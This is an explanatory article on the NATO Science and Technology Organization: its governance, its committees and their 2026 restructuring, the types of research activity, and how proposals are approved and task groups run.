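# How the NATO Science and Technology Organization is governed, and how its research task groups work

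## What the organization is and who decides

The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) is the body through which NATO's member nations do defence research together. Subjects range from anti-submarine warfare and hypersonic vehicles to the effect of social media on military operations. Most of the researchers are scientists, engineers and analysts employed and paid by government laboratories, armed forces, universities and companies rather than by NATO. They work with colleagues from other countries in temporary teams, each with one defined task. In a 2026 vacancy notice, NATO STO counted more than 5,000 such people working on about 460 activities, which together are called the Collaborative Programme of Work. The purpose set out in the STO's charter is for the nations' and NATO's spending on science to give them a lead in knowledge and technology. Husniaux (2012), in *NATO's Science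 and Technology Organisation*, lists three means of doing this: research itself, help with developing military capabilities, and support for decisions in NATO and in national capitals.

Cooperative research in NATO goes back to 1952, when the alliance founded the Advisory Group for Aerospace Research and Development (AGARD) under the Hungarian-American physicist Theodore von Kármán. A separate Defence Research Group worked alongside it. In 1998 NATO merged the two into the Research and Technology Organisation (RTO). NATO RTO's *RTO New Member Welcome Booklet* (2011) describes the RTO's structure in its last full year. On 1 July 2012 the RTO and the NATO Undersea Research Centre, a maritime laboratory, became the STO. This change came out of a wider reform of NATO's agencies, which NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023) traces to the 2010 Lisbon summit. Husniaux, the first Chief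 Scientist, gave austerity as one motive. Others were the wish for a single governing body over NATO's science and for a senior scientist with a permanent place at headquarters.

### The chain of authority

The North Atlantic Council is NATO's highest political body, and every member nation has a seat on it. The STO is a subsidiary body of the Council and has the same legal status as NATO itself, according to dirs.be's *NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO)*, a Belgian guide for prospective participants. The Science and Technology Board (the Board) governs the STO and reports to the Council through two senior committees: the Military Committee, which represents the nations' armed forces, and the Conference of National Armaments Directors, which brings together the officials who run arms procurement in each country.

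The two reporting lines seem to come from the organization's predecessors. According to SSM's *NATO Bilim ve Teknoloji Organizasyonu (STO) Bilgilendirme Dokümanı* (2017), a guide from the Turkish defence procurement agency, AGARD reported to the Military Committee and the Defence Research Group reported to the armaments directors. When the two merged, the new organization continued to report to both.

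The Scientific and Technical Committees sit below the Board. NATO's documents call the Board "level 1" and the committees "level 2". Each committee covers a broad field such as sensors or human factors. There were seven committees in 2024 and eight in 2026, with a reform under way. Their members come from the nations and from NATO bodies, and they propose new activities and supervise those in progress. Level 3 consists of the technical teams, where national experts do the research. Each team closes when its task is done. Scientists draft proposals, a committee endorses them, and the Board makes the final decision on all the larger kinds of activity.

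### The charter and the Board

The charter dates from June 2012. According to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), which contains the STO's own accounts, the charter makes the Board responsible for governing the STO and for developing, implementing and updating a long-term science and technology strategy for NATO as a whole.

The Board governs the STO directly but has much less control over the rest of NATO's scientific work. Its task there is to promote coherence, according to the strategy (NATO, 2018), by setting common objectives, naming priorities and serving as the point where the various programmes coordinate. The Board also cannot issue the strategy alone. For the revision due in 2025, the plan was for the Board to agree the text, the Council to approve it and defence ministers to endorse it.

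Under the January 2013 edition of its operating procedures, which SSM summarises, the Board reviews the yearly technical programme and budget and sends its recommendations to the armaments directors and the Military Committee for approval. It can create new committees if those two bodies agree. It also writes the rules for setting up, running and disbanding technical teams, and picks the winners of the von Kármán Medal. Nearly the same list appears in the booklet that NATO RTO gave its new members in 2011, so the reform seems to have changed the Board's routine duties rather little, and the bigger change concerned its chair.

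Each of NATO's 32 nations may send up to three members to the Board, from government, universities or industry, but has only one vote, which its principal member casts. Members are typically responsible for their country's defence research budget and programmes. Representatives of other NATO bodies also sit on the Board, but the national members make the decisions, according to NATO STO's *STO at a Glance*. The Board approves new research activities by unanimity, so one objection is enough to stop a project. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* shows this approval as the last step before work begins. The Board normally uses a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if no nation objects before a deadline.

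The Board meets in spring and autumn. According to the Turkish account, since 2013 the spring meeting has combined a strategic planning session with an executive session, and the autumn meeting has combined a plenary with another executive session. The RTO's board had followed a similar pattern. According to its booklet, the planning session covered the period two to five years ahead, and the board made formal decisions in the executive session, which the principal members attended with at most one aide each. The autumn meeting was larger, with about 150 participants over four days, and the member nations took turns hosting it. The current Board also makes decisions in writing between meetings, and a Finance and Audit Sub-Group prepares its decisions on money and financial risk.

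### The Chief Scientist

Under the charter, the Chief Scientist chairs the Board, serves as senior scientific adviser to NATO's leadership, and heads the Office of the Chief Scientist in Brussels. The Council appoints the Chief Scientist on the Board's recommendation. It chose Steen Søndergaard for a three-year term that began on 1 July 2025, as NATO (2025) announced. Søndergaard is a Danish engineer with a background in sensors and electronic warfare, and he directed the Danish Defence Research Center from 2016 to 2025, according to NATO STO's *Mr Steen Søndergaard*. His predecessor, Bryan Wells, came from the British defence ministry and took office in July 2019, according to The Alphen Group's *Dr Bryan Wells*. Wells stayed for six years, which suggests that a Chief Scientist can serve more than one term.

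The RTO's board elected its own chairman from candidates nominated by the nations, and only the principal members could vote. Since 2012 the Council has made the final decision on the chair, who has been an official with a full-time presence at headquarters. The Board still has a strong influence on the choice because the Council acts on its recommendation. But a chair appointed by the Council is in a different position from a national delegate elected by colleagues, and the difference matters most when he has to speak for science to generals and ambassadors.

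The Board's chair runs one of the three executive bodies that the Board oversees. He has less authority over the other two, which have their own directors. According to dirs.be, his daily task is to make sure that those two bodies comply with the Board's decisions.

### The three executive bodies

The Office of the Chief Scientist supports him in all three roles. Its staff plan the Board's meetings, manage its documents and follow up its decisions with the other executive bodies, according to NATO STO's advertisement for a Board support officer. They also prepare his scientific advice. The office runs on common funding, meaning NATO budgets to which the member nations contribute, and the nations screen its budget proposal every year.

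A researcher is more likely to deal with the Collaboration Support Office (CSO) in Neuilly-sur-Seine, on the edge of Paris. It is also paid for by common funding. Its mandate is to give executive and administrative support to the committees and their teams. According to NATO STO's page on the office, it also links national scientists with NATO's military side and maintains the databases and the website. The committees, and ultimately the nations, decide the content of the research.

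Patrick Aufort, a French major general, has directed the CSO since 1 July 2026, also on a three-year term. He had led France's Defence Innovation Agency since 2023, according to Nordic Defence Sector. He succeeded John-Mikal Størdal, who held the post for five years and had earlier been Norway's principal member on the Board. The people who run and govern the STO come from the same fairly small circle of national defence research officials.

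The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in La Spezia, Italy, works differently. It is a laboratory with its own scientists and two research ships, the *Alliance* and the *Leonardo*, and customers pay for everything it does. Its largest customer as of 2022 was Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares future capabilities. Defence ministries, companies, universities and the European Union also buy its work.

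### How the Chief Scientist produces advice

Some of the advice is planned, including von Kármán horizon scans, which are short studies that inform senior leaders about an emerging or disruptive field of science. One scan in 2023 covered artificial intelligence, and the STO listed it in that year's highlights among several initiatives that brought together experts from NATO and allied countries. *Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043*, a much bigger report from the same year, looks two decades ahead. Its first volume gives policymakers an overview, and its second covers each field in more depth. The STO surveyed its network of researchers to gather evidence for the report and used software that searches millions of articles and abstracts for early signs of new technology.

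Other advice is a response to a question from headquarters. NATO Science & Technology Board's *NATO Chief Scientist's Pool of Experts 2026* (2026) describes the usual method. A small team in the Chief Scientist's office searches the STO's research database and the maritime centre's reports. If these are out of date or do not cover the subject, the team turns to open sources and informal contacts, or asks the CSO to find someone in the research network. The team does not always have time for this. The Secretary General's office once wanted advice within two days on scientific trends that might affect policy over the next six to nine months. On another occasion, the Council needed a scientist's help at short notice during an exercise.

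On 12 November 2024, Wells proposed a pool of experts as a remedy in the NATO Science & Technology Board paper *Establishing the Chief Scientist's Pool of Experts* (2024). The Board had until 27 November to object. The pool began in 2025, according to the Board's call for nominations of 18 March 2026. Each year the Chief Scientist's office names the fields in which it needs people. The 2026 list has eight, including hypersonics, synthetic biology, cognitive warfare and nuclear deterrence. Nations and the maritime centre nominate candidates with NATO Secret clearance. If there are too many, the office draws up a shortlist, taking balance between countries into account. The Chief Scientist makes the final choice.

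An expert joins for three years in principle, works an average of five days a year, and receives half a day of online training about NATO. The work includes writing short reports, briefing senior committees and supporting war games. NATO pays a daily rate to experts who need a contract, while government employees may do the work as part of their jobs. The pool is for rapid requests, when using nationally funded experts would not be appropriate. For less urgent questions, the office runs a separate programme that awards experts one-year research grants by competitive tender.

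The nations decide whether to nominate experts, and they control their experts' time, including whether national work comes first. The office normally has to ask the nominating country before it uses an expert. In an urgent case it may telephone the expert directly, but it must tell the country as soon as possible afterwards.

### What the Board and the Chief Scientist cannot order

Neither the Board nor the Chief Scientist can order a nation to take part in a research activity or to pay for one. The collaborative programme is voluntary, and Husniaux described it at the outset as a forum where nations "elect to share national resources". Before a preparatory team starts work, the committee asks each of its member nations whether it is willing to commit people and money, and any nation that declines stays out. Approval also requires unanimity, so the Board could hardly impose a project on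 a member that objected.

Nations can stay out of research, but they support the two commonly funded offices through NATO's shared budgets whether or not they join a particular team. The NATO Science & Technology Board and the Chief Scientist do not control those budgets. The nations review what the offices ask for, and NATO's Budget Committee examines their spending twice a year. For example, one version of the November 2024 proposal had the Chief Scientist assign the annual budget for the pool of experts from whatever funds were available, but in the version that the Board circulated again in 2026, he has to request the money.

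The Board can steer the programme by publishing priorities, at present ten areas of science with 42 narrower targets. Committees use them to look for new topics or to check the ones they have. In March 2022 the Board also agreed on a series of "challenges" to the programme. For each challenge, a nation offers to lead on a subject, gathers specialists and, within 24 months, delivers a statement of the problem and a set of projects for the committees to consider. Norway took cognitive warfare, which concerns attacks on how people think and decide, and 75 participants at its workshop in November 2022 worked out nine projects. Germany took hypersonics and drew about 100 people the following month. The subjects follow the nations' own medium-term funding priorities. According to NATO STO, the long lead time allows governments to set resources aside, though they are free not to.

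## Choosing a committee and a type of activity

A scientist with an idea for joint research must choose which Scientific and Technical Committee to approach. Until 2024 there were seven, six called panels and one called a group. The table lists each committee's field and the number of activities it led on 1 January 2024, according to the programme NATO STO published for that year.

| Committee | Field | Activities |
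|---|---|---|
| Applied Vehicle Technology (AVT) | Vehicles on land, at sea, in the air and in space: structures, materials, propulsion, control | 69 |
| Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) | Health, protection and performance of military personnel; teamwork with machines; cognitive warfare | 66 |
| Information Systems Technology (IST) | Networks, computing, cyber defence, software that supports command decisions | 41 |
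| System Analysis and Studies (SAS) | Analysis of operations, strategy, planning and resilience | 34 |
| Systems Concepts and Integration (SCI) | Whole systems that combine several technologies, such as avionics, countermeasures and space systems | 37 |
| Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET) | Radar, infrared and acoustic sensing, navigation | 67 |
| NATO Modelling and Simulation Group (NMSG, or MSG in activity numbers) | Simulation for training, planning and procurement, and its technical standards | 29 |

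The published total for SET is 63, but the entries in its column add up to 67, which is also the figure needed to reach the overall total of 343.

A proposer does better to choose a committee by the kind of expertise the problem needs than by the object of the research, because the committees' fields often overlap. For example, AVT worked on how drones operate in icing conditions, SET on how to detect small drones in cities, and SCI on how to measure the effectiveness of defences against drones. A proposer who knows the right committee can write directly to its office, and one who is still unsure can ask the national coordinator, the official who arranges a country's participation.

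### Who sits on a committee

Each nation has one vote on a committee, as on the Board. Job titles sometimes show who holds that vote. The Royal Military Academy's *56th SCI Panel Business Meeting*, for example, lists a colleague as the "Belgian Voting Panel Member" at a meeting in Bath in October 2025. A committee has members from the nations and from NATO bodies, as well as members at large, who contribute expertise but have no vote. Members at large can be very senior. Karin Stein, who won the von Kármán Medal in 2024, had served SCI both as chair and as a member at large, according to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*.

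The chair and vice-chair come from the nations. In 2024 a Norwegian and a German led AVT, and an American and a Slovene led HFM. According to NATO STO's *Notification of a “G17” Grade Vacancy* (2026), a member nation provides an executive officer at the CSO, who plans the committee's budget, organises its meetings and oversees the editing of its reports. The committees typically meet in spring and autumn for two to five days, so an idea that arrives just after one meeting can wait about half a year for the next.

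Each committee is also the centre of a much larger community. In 2024, AVT alone had more than 1,000 participants, and its sub-committees guided work on structures and materials, propulsion and power, and flight and fluid physics.

### From seven committees to nine

The committees have changed a good deal since 2024. In September 2022 the Board began a review of the whole collaborative programme, because it thought that a more complex and rapidly changing strategic environment called for more advanced military capabilities. A working group delivered its report a year later, and the Board approved the resulting strategy for 2024–2030 in November 2023, as NATO STO recounts. The strategy has four objectives:

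- to turn research into military advantage quickly and efficiently
- to make the programme a strategic asset for the nations
- to attract the best scientists
- to make sure that people use the results in time

The working group wanted changes to the structure, so that the programme could take up new fields and close gaps between existing ones.

The first structural change was an eighth committee for new fields, Technology and Science Incubation (TSI), which the STO created in 2024 to begin work in 2025. The STO named quantum technology as one of TSI's two themes. The other committees were already working on quantum technology, and the whole programme had 31 quantum-related activities, so part of TSI's task was to identify what was missing. The second theme appears to be biotechnology outside medicine, since four of TSI's seven new activities in 2026 concern quantum technology and the other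 three concern biotechnology.

The larger change came on 1 July 2026. Vojenský technický ústav (2026), a Czech state-owned military research institute, described it in a list of new activities sent to Czech researchers on 19 August. Most committees received a new name, focus and research priorities, and the term "panel" went out of use. The list includes nine committees and shows their new labels beside activity numbers that still contain the old ones, so readers can match the two.

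| Committee since 1 July 2026 | Old labels on its new activities |
|---|---|
| Command, Control, Communication, Computing, Cyber and Information (C5I) | IST |
| Human Systems, Performance and Medicine (HPM) | HFM |
| Platform Systems and Technologies (PST) | AVT: vehicles, propulsion, materials |
| Kinetic Effects (KIE) | AVT: strike weapons and munitions |
| Non-Kinetic Effects (NKE) | SCI: countermeasures, decoys, electronic warfare |
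| Systems, Analysis and Concepts (SAC) | SAS, and one activity from SCI |
| Sensing Technologies (SET) | SET |
| Modeling and Simulation (NMS) | MSG |
| Technology and Science Incubation (TSI) | TSI |

Only AVT and SCI have clearly had their work passed to more than one successor. Matching them to their successors is less certain than for the other committees, because the list has only two activities under Kinetic Effects and five under Non-Kinetic Effects. A proposer whose subject falls in either of the old fields should check with the CSO before writing to anyone else.

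Old activity numbers will stay in use for some time. A symposium on quantum technology, planned for Båstad, Sweden, on 20–22 October 2026, kept the number IST-SET-226 although C5I had taken over support for it. The STO scheduled C5I's first plenary meeting for the same place and dates. According to NATO's *Quantum Technology for Defence and Security*, the new committee has three subgroups, covering intelligent information systems, communication and networks, and information assurance and cyber.

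The STO very probably has nine committees, although NATO's own documents give different numbers. Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*, a Finnish account of the 2026 programme, lists nine and calls the restructuring the most significant in more than two decades. Its author used Microsoft Copilot to help write it, so it would be weak evidence alone, but the Czech list names all nine. Two CSO vacancy notices with closing dates in August 2026 still count eight. One of them, NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Executive Officer Kinetic Effects (KIE) 2026* (2026), is for a post on a committee that was not among the earlier eight. It also contains a sentence about hiring a staff officer for a different part of the organization that matches the other notice, so it seems to reuse standard wording.

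### The Capability Coordination Groups

The reform also introduced Capability Coordination Groups, each covering one military domain, such as air. They are meant to address an old problem in defence research, where a team finishes good work but nobody who develops equipment or plans forces uses it. The groups are supposed to tell capability developers in NATO and the nations what research is available, and to tell the committees which military gaps are urgent.

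NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026* (2026) describes the officer's daily work. The officer builds a network of members from the nations and NATO bodies, works with them to identify gaps that research could help fill, and compares these gaps with the committees' current work. The officer uses this comparison to help draw up research roadmaps and to recommend new activities to the committees.

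The groups could both help proposers and comment on their proposals. The officer may assist with a Technical Activity Proposal, the document used to seek approval for an activity, especially the part on military relevance. The officer also assesses other new proposals for their relevance to the domain and sends comments to the committee. These duties are only advisory, but a proposal that a coordination group has requested will presumably be easier to get approved, and basic research with no obvious user may be harder. The air post was due to be filled only from October 2026, so there has been little time to see either effect.

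### Where work on artificial intelligence goes

No committee has artificial intelligence to itself. Four activities from recent years show how the subject divides:

- HFM-IST-366, a workshop on how to involve stakeholders in the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI
- AVT-411, a workshop on machine learning in the design of military vehicles
- SAS-207, a task group on natural language processing, which the Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists for 2025–2027
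- IST-ET-137, an exploratory team on frameworks for weighing the risks and opportunities of military AI, with a start date of 27 May 2026

Research on AI itself usually goes to the information committee (IST, now C5I), while research that uses AI as a tool usually goes to the committee whose subject it serves. For example, SET held a specialists' meeting on machine learning in radar, and SAS has a task group on AI tools for operational planning. In the Czech list, 13 of the 97 activities have AI in their titles. Nine of these belong to C5I, two to modelling and simulation, and one each to SAC and SET.

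IST-192 is an exception to this pattern. It built ANTICIPE, a prototype that extracts critical information for commanders, and tried it in a NATO exercise based on Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause. Much of the team's research there was on human factors, namely how far operators trusted the tool and how it affected their workload and situational awareness. HFM might as easily have led that work, and it did lead HFM-330, on human control over AI-based systems. In such cases, the choice of committee probably depends on where the proposer already has contacts and which nations' members are interested.

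### Joint activities

A proposer whose problem needs more than one kind of expertise can ask for a joint activity between committees. The activity's number lists the participating committees, starting with the leader, so HFM led HFM-IST-366 and IST joined it. AVT and HFM have a joint task group on PFAS, a family of persistent chemicals, in soil and water. AVT provides expertise in munitions and materials, and HFM provides expertise in health. An exploratory team on robots that detect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards combines SET, HFM and AVT.

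Joint activities are common but far from standard. In the Czech list, 14 of the 97 activities involve more than one committee, judging by their numbers or titles. SET takes part in seven of them, which is natural because the other committees' systems use its sensors. NATO STO treats joint work as an additional tool and not as a goal in itself. Using a single committee is simpler if it can find the necessary experts in its own community.

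### The types of activity

The other choice is what type of activity to propose. The STO offers twelve types, and the following numbers of each were in progress or planned on 1 January 2024.

| Type | Purpose | Length | Mainly for | Product | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research task group | Solve a specific research problem | Up to 3 years | Researchers and military users | Usually a technical report, sometimes also a demonstration or field trial | 199 |
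| Exploratory team | Test whether an idea merits a larger activity | Short | The committee | A proposal or advice | 63 |
| Workshop | Intensive exchange on one topic | Days | Experts | Proceedings | 14 |
| Specialists' meeting | Exchange of current knowledge | Days | Specialists | Proceedings | 15 |
| Symposium | Talks and posters on a scientific or applied subject | Days | A wider research community | A publication | 15 |
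| Lecture series | Teach advanced science | Two-day events | Junior and mid-level scientists | Educational notes | 10 |
| Technical course | Teach practical knowledge | Up to four sessions | Military decision-makers | No compulsory publication | 5 |
| Long-term scientific study | Judge how technology will affect operations | Varies | Military planners | Report with recommendations | 1 |
| Military application study | Find technology for an operational shortcoming | Rapid | Military users | An assessment | 0 |
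| AGARDograph | Record knowledge of lasting value on one technical subject | Up to 3 years | Scientists and engineers | A monograph | 1 |
| Specialist team | Deal with a specialist question outside the regular programme | Varies | Those who need the answer | Varies | 15 |
| Support project | Help one nation's project with expertise from others | Varies | The supported nation | Status and final reports | 5 |

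The published table lists five long-term studies under AVT, but this is another misprint, because the row and column add up only if the figure is one.

**Research.** A task group is the normal choice for a problem that needs new experiments, models or analysis, and well over half of the programme consists of these groups. Each team is limited to three years, but a later team can continue its subject. AVT-346 worked on predicting where the air flow over hypersonic vehicles of complex shape becomes turbulent, and AVT-439 is due to continue that work in January 2027 with realistic conditions. HFM-342, on the management of command and control systems over their lifetime, has a successor whose title adds "the next generation". A proposer can therefore choose a question that fits into three years and leave the rest for a later group.

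An exploratory team suits an idea that is still vague, or one whose feasibility the committee doubts. HFM used one for research on menstrual health in servicewomen. That team was in the 2024 programme and became a task group, HFM-405, with a start date of April 2026. HFM had 21 of the 63 exploratory teams in January 2024, more than twice as many as any other committee. A proposer with a mature plan and willing partners can skip this step and apply directly for a task group.

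**Meetings.** Workshops, specialists' meetings and symposia bring together existing knowledge, so they are the wrong choice for a problem that needs new research. Their official definitions are rather similar, but a symposium has the widest reach, with keynote speeches, talks and posters, while a workshop is for concentrated discussion of one topic. A meeting can also help to shape later research. SCI held a two-day specialists' meeting on multi-domain operations in October 2024, and the discussions helped in preparing new activities on the same subject. Other meetings accompany a task group, as when AVT had a meeting and a task group with almost the same title on water pollution at live-fire ranges.

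For teaching, the choice between a lecture series and a technical course depends on the audience. AVT-377, a lecture series, introduces scientists to quantum computing for fluid dynamics. Technical courses are for people who make military decisions and can be practical, like Nordic Pine 2025, a SAS course on hybrid threats to renewable energy systems.

**Studies and monographs.** A long-term scientific study starts with a technology and examines what it will mean for military operations. It includes a brainstorming meeting called a Multinational Exercise. The only one in January 2024 dealt with the threat from hypersonic weapons. A military application study starts with an operational shortcoming and looks for technology that might remedy it. The AGARDograph, named after the STO's 1952 predecessor, is for one or a few authors who want to record established knowledge. All three are rare, and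 none appears among the 97 activities in the Czech list.

**Special cases.** A specialist team suits a narrow task with a definite customer. One AVT team gave technical support to NATO's project for a new generation of military helicopters. The modelling and simulation group had nine of the 15 specialist teams in January 2024. NATO STO defines the work of specialist teams as outside its programme but counts the teams within it. A support project suits a national project that needs expertise from abroad; one example concerned hybrid electric propulsion for drones. Support projects have their own funding rules.

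### Which types are fast

Only the military application study is defined as a quick activity, but none was in progress in January 2024, so a proposer could find few recent examples to follow. An exploratory team is quick to start because the committee can normally set it up without the Board's approval, but it gives only a preliminary answer, and the main research has to wait. A task group can take less than its full three years. For example, the Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists one SAS group for 2026 only.

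A meeting lasts only a few days, but the whole process takes much longer, because the organisers first need a programme, speakers and a host, and the proceedings come afterwards. C5I's 2027 conference on military communications, for example, had a formal start date of 8 July 2026. A specialist team or a short task group is probably more realistic than a symposium for a nation that wants an answer within months.

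### How the programme is growing

The January 2024 total of 343 included activities due to begin later that year and some that had finished their work but were awaiting publication. The committees add activities after each round of meetings, so the total was bound to rise. NATO STO counted more than 400 by the end of the year and about 460 in mid-2026.

The list from Vojenský technický ústav gives a partial picture of the mix of activity types in 2026. It covers new activities open to Czech experts and exploratory teams that began in 2025 or 2026. It has 97 entries: 52 task groups, 21 exploratory teams, nine specialist teams, six symposia, four specialists' meetings, three workshops, one lecture series and one technical course. Task groups make up 54 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in January 2024, but this difference may mean very little. Task groups last longer than most other activities,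 so their share is larger in a count of everything in progress than in a list of new starts.

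## Getting a proposal approved and running a task group

A nation, a scientist already working in a team, a committee member or a NATO body can propose a research topic. According to NATO STO's programme for 2024, a proposal needs support from at least four nations and unanimous endorsement from a committee. Anything larger than an exploratory team also needs the Board's approval. These rules predate the committee reform of July 2026, which may have changed some details.

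### Finding four nations

The four-nation rule is older than the STO. In 2011 the NATO RTO required at least four nations in every technical team and expected one of them to lead it. The aim was presumably to reserve NATO's name and staff for work of fairly wide interest, since two or three countries can cooperate on their own.

A committee member's support helps little unless a laboratory in the member's country releases a scientist. NATO RTO therefore wanted members with enough authority to find experts and make commitments their governments would keep. For a proposer, a named expert who is willing to take part is better evidence of support than another country on the list of supporters.

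A draft proposal from 2019 shows how uncertain support can be at this stage. The information committee, IST, met on 13–17 May that year to decide on new activities. Turkey's Council of Higher Education sent the draft proposals to every Turkish university in a letter, *NATO IST Panel Faaliyetleri* (Er, 2019). One concerned the management and protection of networks that allies share on missions. It invited institutes in seven countries, but it had no team leader or end date, and the Netherlands would lead only if no other nation wanted to.

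### Testing the idea in an exploratory team

When an idea is still vague, an exploratory team studies whether it is feasible, completes the Technical Activity Proposal and sends it to the committee's office.

Er reports that in May 2019 the Turkish defence ministry gave the maximum length of an exploratory team as one year. NATO STO's 2024 definition doesn't specify a length, but one year still seems to be the normal expectation. VTÚSP's *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO* (2024), an earlier list of proposed activities from the Czech military research institute, told researchers that teams begun in 2024 would probably return in 2025 as proposals for other kinds of activity.

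The wait for a task group is often longer than a year. An exploratory team on air flow over hypersonic vehicles in realistic conditions had a start date of 1 January 2025, and the task group on that subject, AVT-439, is due to begin in January 2027. Another team began work on autonomous transport swarms in December 2024, and its subject became a task group, SAS-218, in 2026, according to the Turkish defence ministry (MSB) list *NATO SAS Paneli Devam Eden/Yeni Başlayacak Faaliyetler*. Even an approved group can start late. In autumn 2024, VTÚSP expected HFM-405, on servicewomen's menstrual health, to start on 15 April 2025, but the date later became April 2026.

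### Writing the proposal

The Technical Activity Proposal is a form of a few pages. In the 2019 version, the first page had fields for the type of activity, its dates, the lead nation, the team leader, the nations invited, the security classification and the resources needed. The proposer also had to state whether countries outside NATO could join. The CSO filled in the reference number, the approval dates and the nations that had endorsed the activity. The proposer then wrote under seven headings:

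- background
- military relevance
- scientific objectives
- expected achievements
- scientific topics
- links with other work
- exploitation and impact

A Norwegian proposal from the same meeting, on how one nation's soldiers could control another nation's ground robots, used the form well. It named the technical standards the group would examine and described a planned joint experiment in which each nation would apply the chosen standards to its own equipment. Participants were expected to bring a vehicle, a control unit, a compatible component or relevant expertise. The proposal also explained how the work would go beyond that of an earlier group, IST-149, which had dealt with driving robots by remote control.

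A proposal for an exploratory team on the life cycle of AI systems gave much less detail. Its section on military relevance referred the reader to another proposal, and its section on exploitation and impact was blank. These gaps matter less for an exploratory team, which exists partly to write a better proposal, than for a task group that will occupy scientists for three years.

A proposal should also fit NATO's research priorities, which included 42 "targets of emphasis" as of 2024. NATO adopted the priorities in 2017 and has since updated them. The 2019 form had no separate field for them, so the Norwegian team named the two areas its work served, autonomy and communications, under the last heading.

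The check is probably a weak filter, because most defence research is likely to fit at least one of the 42 targets. NATO also has a shorter list of emerging and disruptive technologies, nine as of 2024, but it includes artificial intelligence, so an AI proposal passes easily. The new Capability Coordination Groups may be a harder test, because their staff comment on whether a proposal meets a known military need.

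### Approval by the committee and the Board

The committee receives the proposal before its spring or autumn meeting so that members have time to consult in their own countries. All members must agree to it. If one nation objects, the proposer can change the text or the scope, but a proposal that still fails has to wait for the next meeting. Once the committee approves a task group, the proposal goes to the Board, where it passes if no nation objects within about two weeks.

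NATO RTO's booklet of August 2011 gives the fullest account of what happens after an objection. At that time the office near Paris e-mailed each proposal to the principal members, with copies to the national coordinators, and asked for confirmation of receipt, so a nation was unlikely to consent by accident because a message had been lost. If a nation objected, the parties first tried to settle the matter between themselves. If they failed, the board took it up at its next executive session. The board recorded the result at that session either way.

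The STO may have changed this procedure since 2011, but the Board's 2024 meeting dates suggest how long a delay could last. The Board met on 19–21 March and 17–19 September, so an unresolved objection in May would have held up a proposal for about four months, unless the Board settled it in writing. The start date on the form would pass with the approval date still blank.

### Is unanimity worth it?

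The argument for unanimity is that task groups draw on things all the nations share. A report carries NATO's name, the CSO spends common funds on supporting the team, and some groups exchange classified information. A government may reasonably want to refuse consent on a sensitive subject. The silence procedure also makes consent easy, because a ministry with no objection doesn't have to reply.

A nation that dislikes a project can already stay out of it. The veto also lets it stop other nations from putting their own scientists on the project under NATO's name, and it could do so for reasons that have little to do with the research. Silence is also poor evidence of support. A proposal can pass with four willing nations and 28 indifferent ones, and the indifferent ones are unlikely to use the results.

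The programme has grown quickly since 2024 despite vetoes. But the number of activities doesn't include proposals that scientists dropped or weakened because they expected an objection, and these may be more common than open vetoes. Unanimity still seems a reasonable requirement for a voluntary programme, provided that nations object early. A nation that objects in the committee leaves the proposer time to rewrite the text, while one that waits for the Board can delay a team that has already found its people and money.

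### Running the group

The lead nation normally provides the chair, and the committee assigns one of its members as a mentor to keep the team in touch with the committee. In a 2019 proposal on secure underwater communications, Britain was to lead, and both the team leader and the mentor came from Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Sharing an employer is convenient, but a mentor from another country would probably be quicker to report that a team was in trouble. The other participants are either active members or observers, in dirs.be's terms. Observers are passive, so a long list of participants can exaggerate how many people are doing the work.

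Most of the research takes place in national laboratories between meetings. The Norwegian robot group planned about two meetings a year, and the underwater group planned sessions of two to four days. The three-year period may begin some time before the members meet. SAS-SCI-209, on adding lasers and other directed energy weapons to NATO's forces, formally started on 20 January 2025. It first met in person in April, at the CSO, with experts from seven nations and from NATO's communications agency, according to MSB's *NATO Science and Technology (STO) Key Publications*.

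A group is vulnerable if its lead nation loses interest or its chair changes jobs. Cancelled meetings and missing contributions are likely early signs. In 2011 the committee recommended the lead nation for each team, so it would presumably also look for a replacement. Ordinary members can cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. SSM complained in 2017 that Turkey changed its government representatives on the committees so often that knowledge was lost. SSM recommended that Turkey stay in each working group for at least three years.

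**Trials and demonstrations.** Some groups test their results in the field. A Cooperative Demonstration of Technology tries out new or civilian technology in military conditions. These events let military users see the technology, but they depend on several nations having equipment ready at the same time. In the Norwegian plan, if a nation had fallen behind with its own robot, the group would have had less to test.

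**The time limit.** The three-year maximum already applied in 2011, when only the board could extend it.

### The report and its release

A task group usually ends with a technical report, which the CSO publishes. The proposal sets the activity's classification. The underwater group was to work at the NATO Restricted level, for which participants need a security clearance, while the robot group was NATO Unclassified.

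Work labelled NATO Unclassified is not necessarily public, because public release has a separate label. Of the 56 task groups on the Czech list of autumn 2024, 39 were NATO Unclassified, nine were NATO Secret and only eight were labelled for public release. A university researcher who needs to publish should therefore settle the label before joining. The STO puts its publicly releasable reports online. In 2011 NATO RTO recommended that each nation have a distribution centre, often a defence library, to send reports to the people who might need them.

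Publication can take a long time. HFM-319, which studied how to measure soldiers' mental load, was no longer among the continuing groups in the 2024 programme, but the STO announced its report only in March 2025, probably more than a year after the work ended.

An unused report is harder to detect than a late one, because the team has closed and its members have gone back to other work. Some proposals make it possible to check whether the results were used. For example, the underwater group promised to develop security standards for NATO, so anyone can later check whether NATO adopted them. The 2019 exploratory proposal's promise to "systematize" the development of AI is much harder to check.

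### A worked timeline

The following dates are for an imaginary proposal to IST that meets no obstacles. Only the April 2024 meeting is a real event.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22–26 April 2024 | The committee, meeting in Koblenz, agrees to an exploratory team |
| June 2024 | The exploratory team starts work |
| Early 2025 | The team sends its finished proposal to the committee's office |
| Spring 2025 | The committee endorses the proposal unanimously |
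| May or June 2025 | The Board's silence period of about two weeks ends without an objection |
| Mid-2025 | The task group starts |
| Mid-2028 | The task group reaches its three-year limit |
| Late 2028 or 2029 | The CSO publishes the report |

The start dates are realistic. An exploratory team on underwater optical communications began on 26 June 2024, about two months after the spring meeting of its lead committee, SET. The 2019 underwater communications group planned to start in July, after a committee meeting in May.

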